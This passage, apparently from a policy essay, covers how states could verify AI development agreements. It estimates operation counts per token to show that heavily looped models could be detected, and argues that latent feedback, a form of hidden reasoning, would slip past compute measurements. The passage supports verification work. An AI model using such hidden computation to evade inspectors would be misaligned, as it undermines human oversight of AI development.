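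The country would still have to prove that the submitted model was the one it used. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), on verifying AI development agreements, expects basic methods for identifying models to be available soon but warns that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. It also says the science of evaluations is too immature to measure frontier capabilities reliably. Ansari found that none of the 20 methods in the study was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

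Hardware that counts operations could detect some architectures better than others. A standard model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to produce a million tokens. If the whole model ran four times per token, it would need about 8 × 10¹⁷. Inspectors who knew the model's size and how much text it had processed would notice the difference.

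Measurements of computation would probably miss latent feedback, because Wang and colleagues' method adds less than 1% to the computation per token, and even an accurate counter could not distinguish that from ordinary variation. Inspectors would need to see the program that ran the model and confirm that nobody had replaced it. An international ban on heavy looping could therefore be practical sooner than a ban on all latent reasoning, although latent feedback allows far longer hidden computations.
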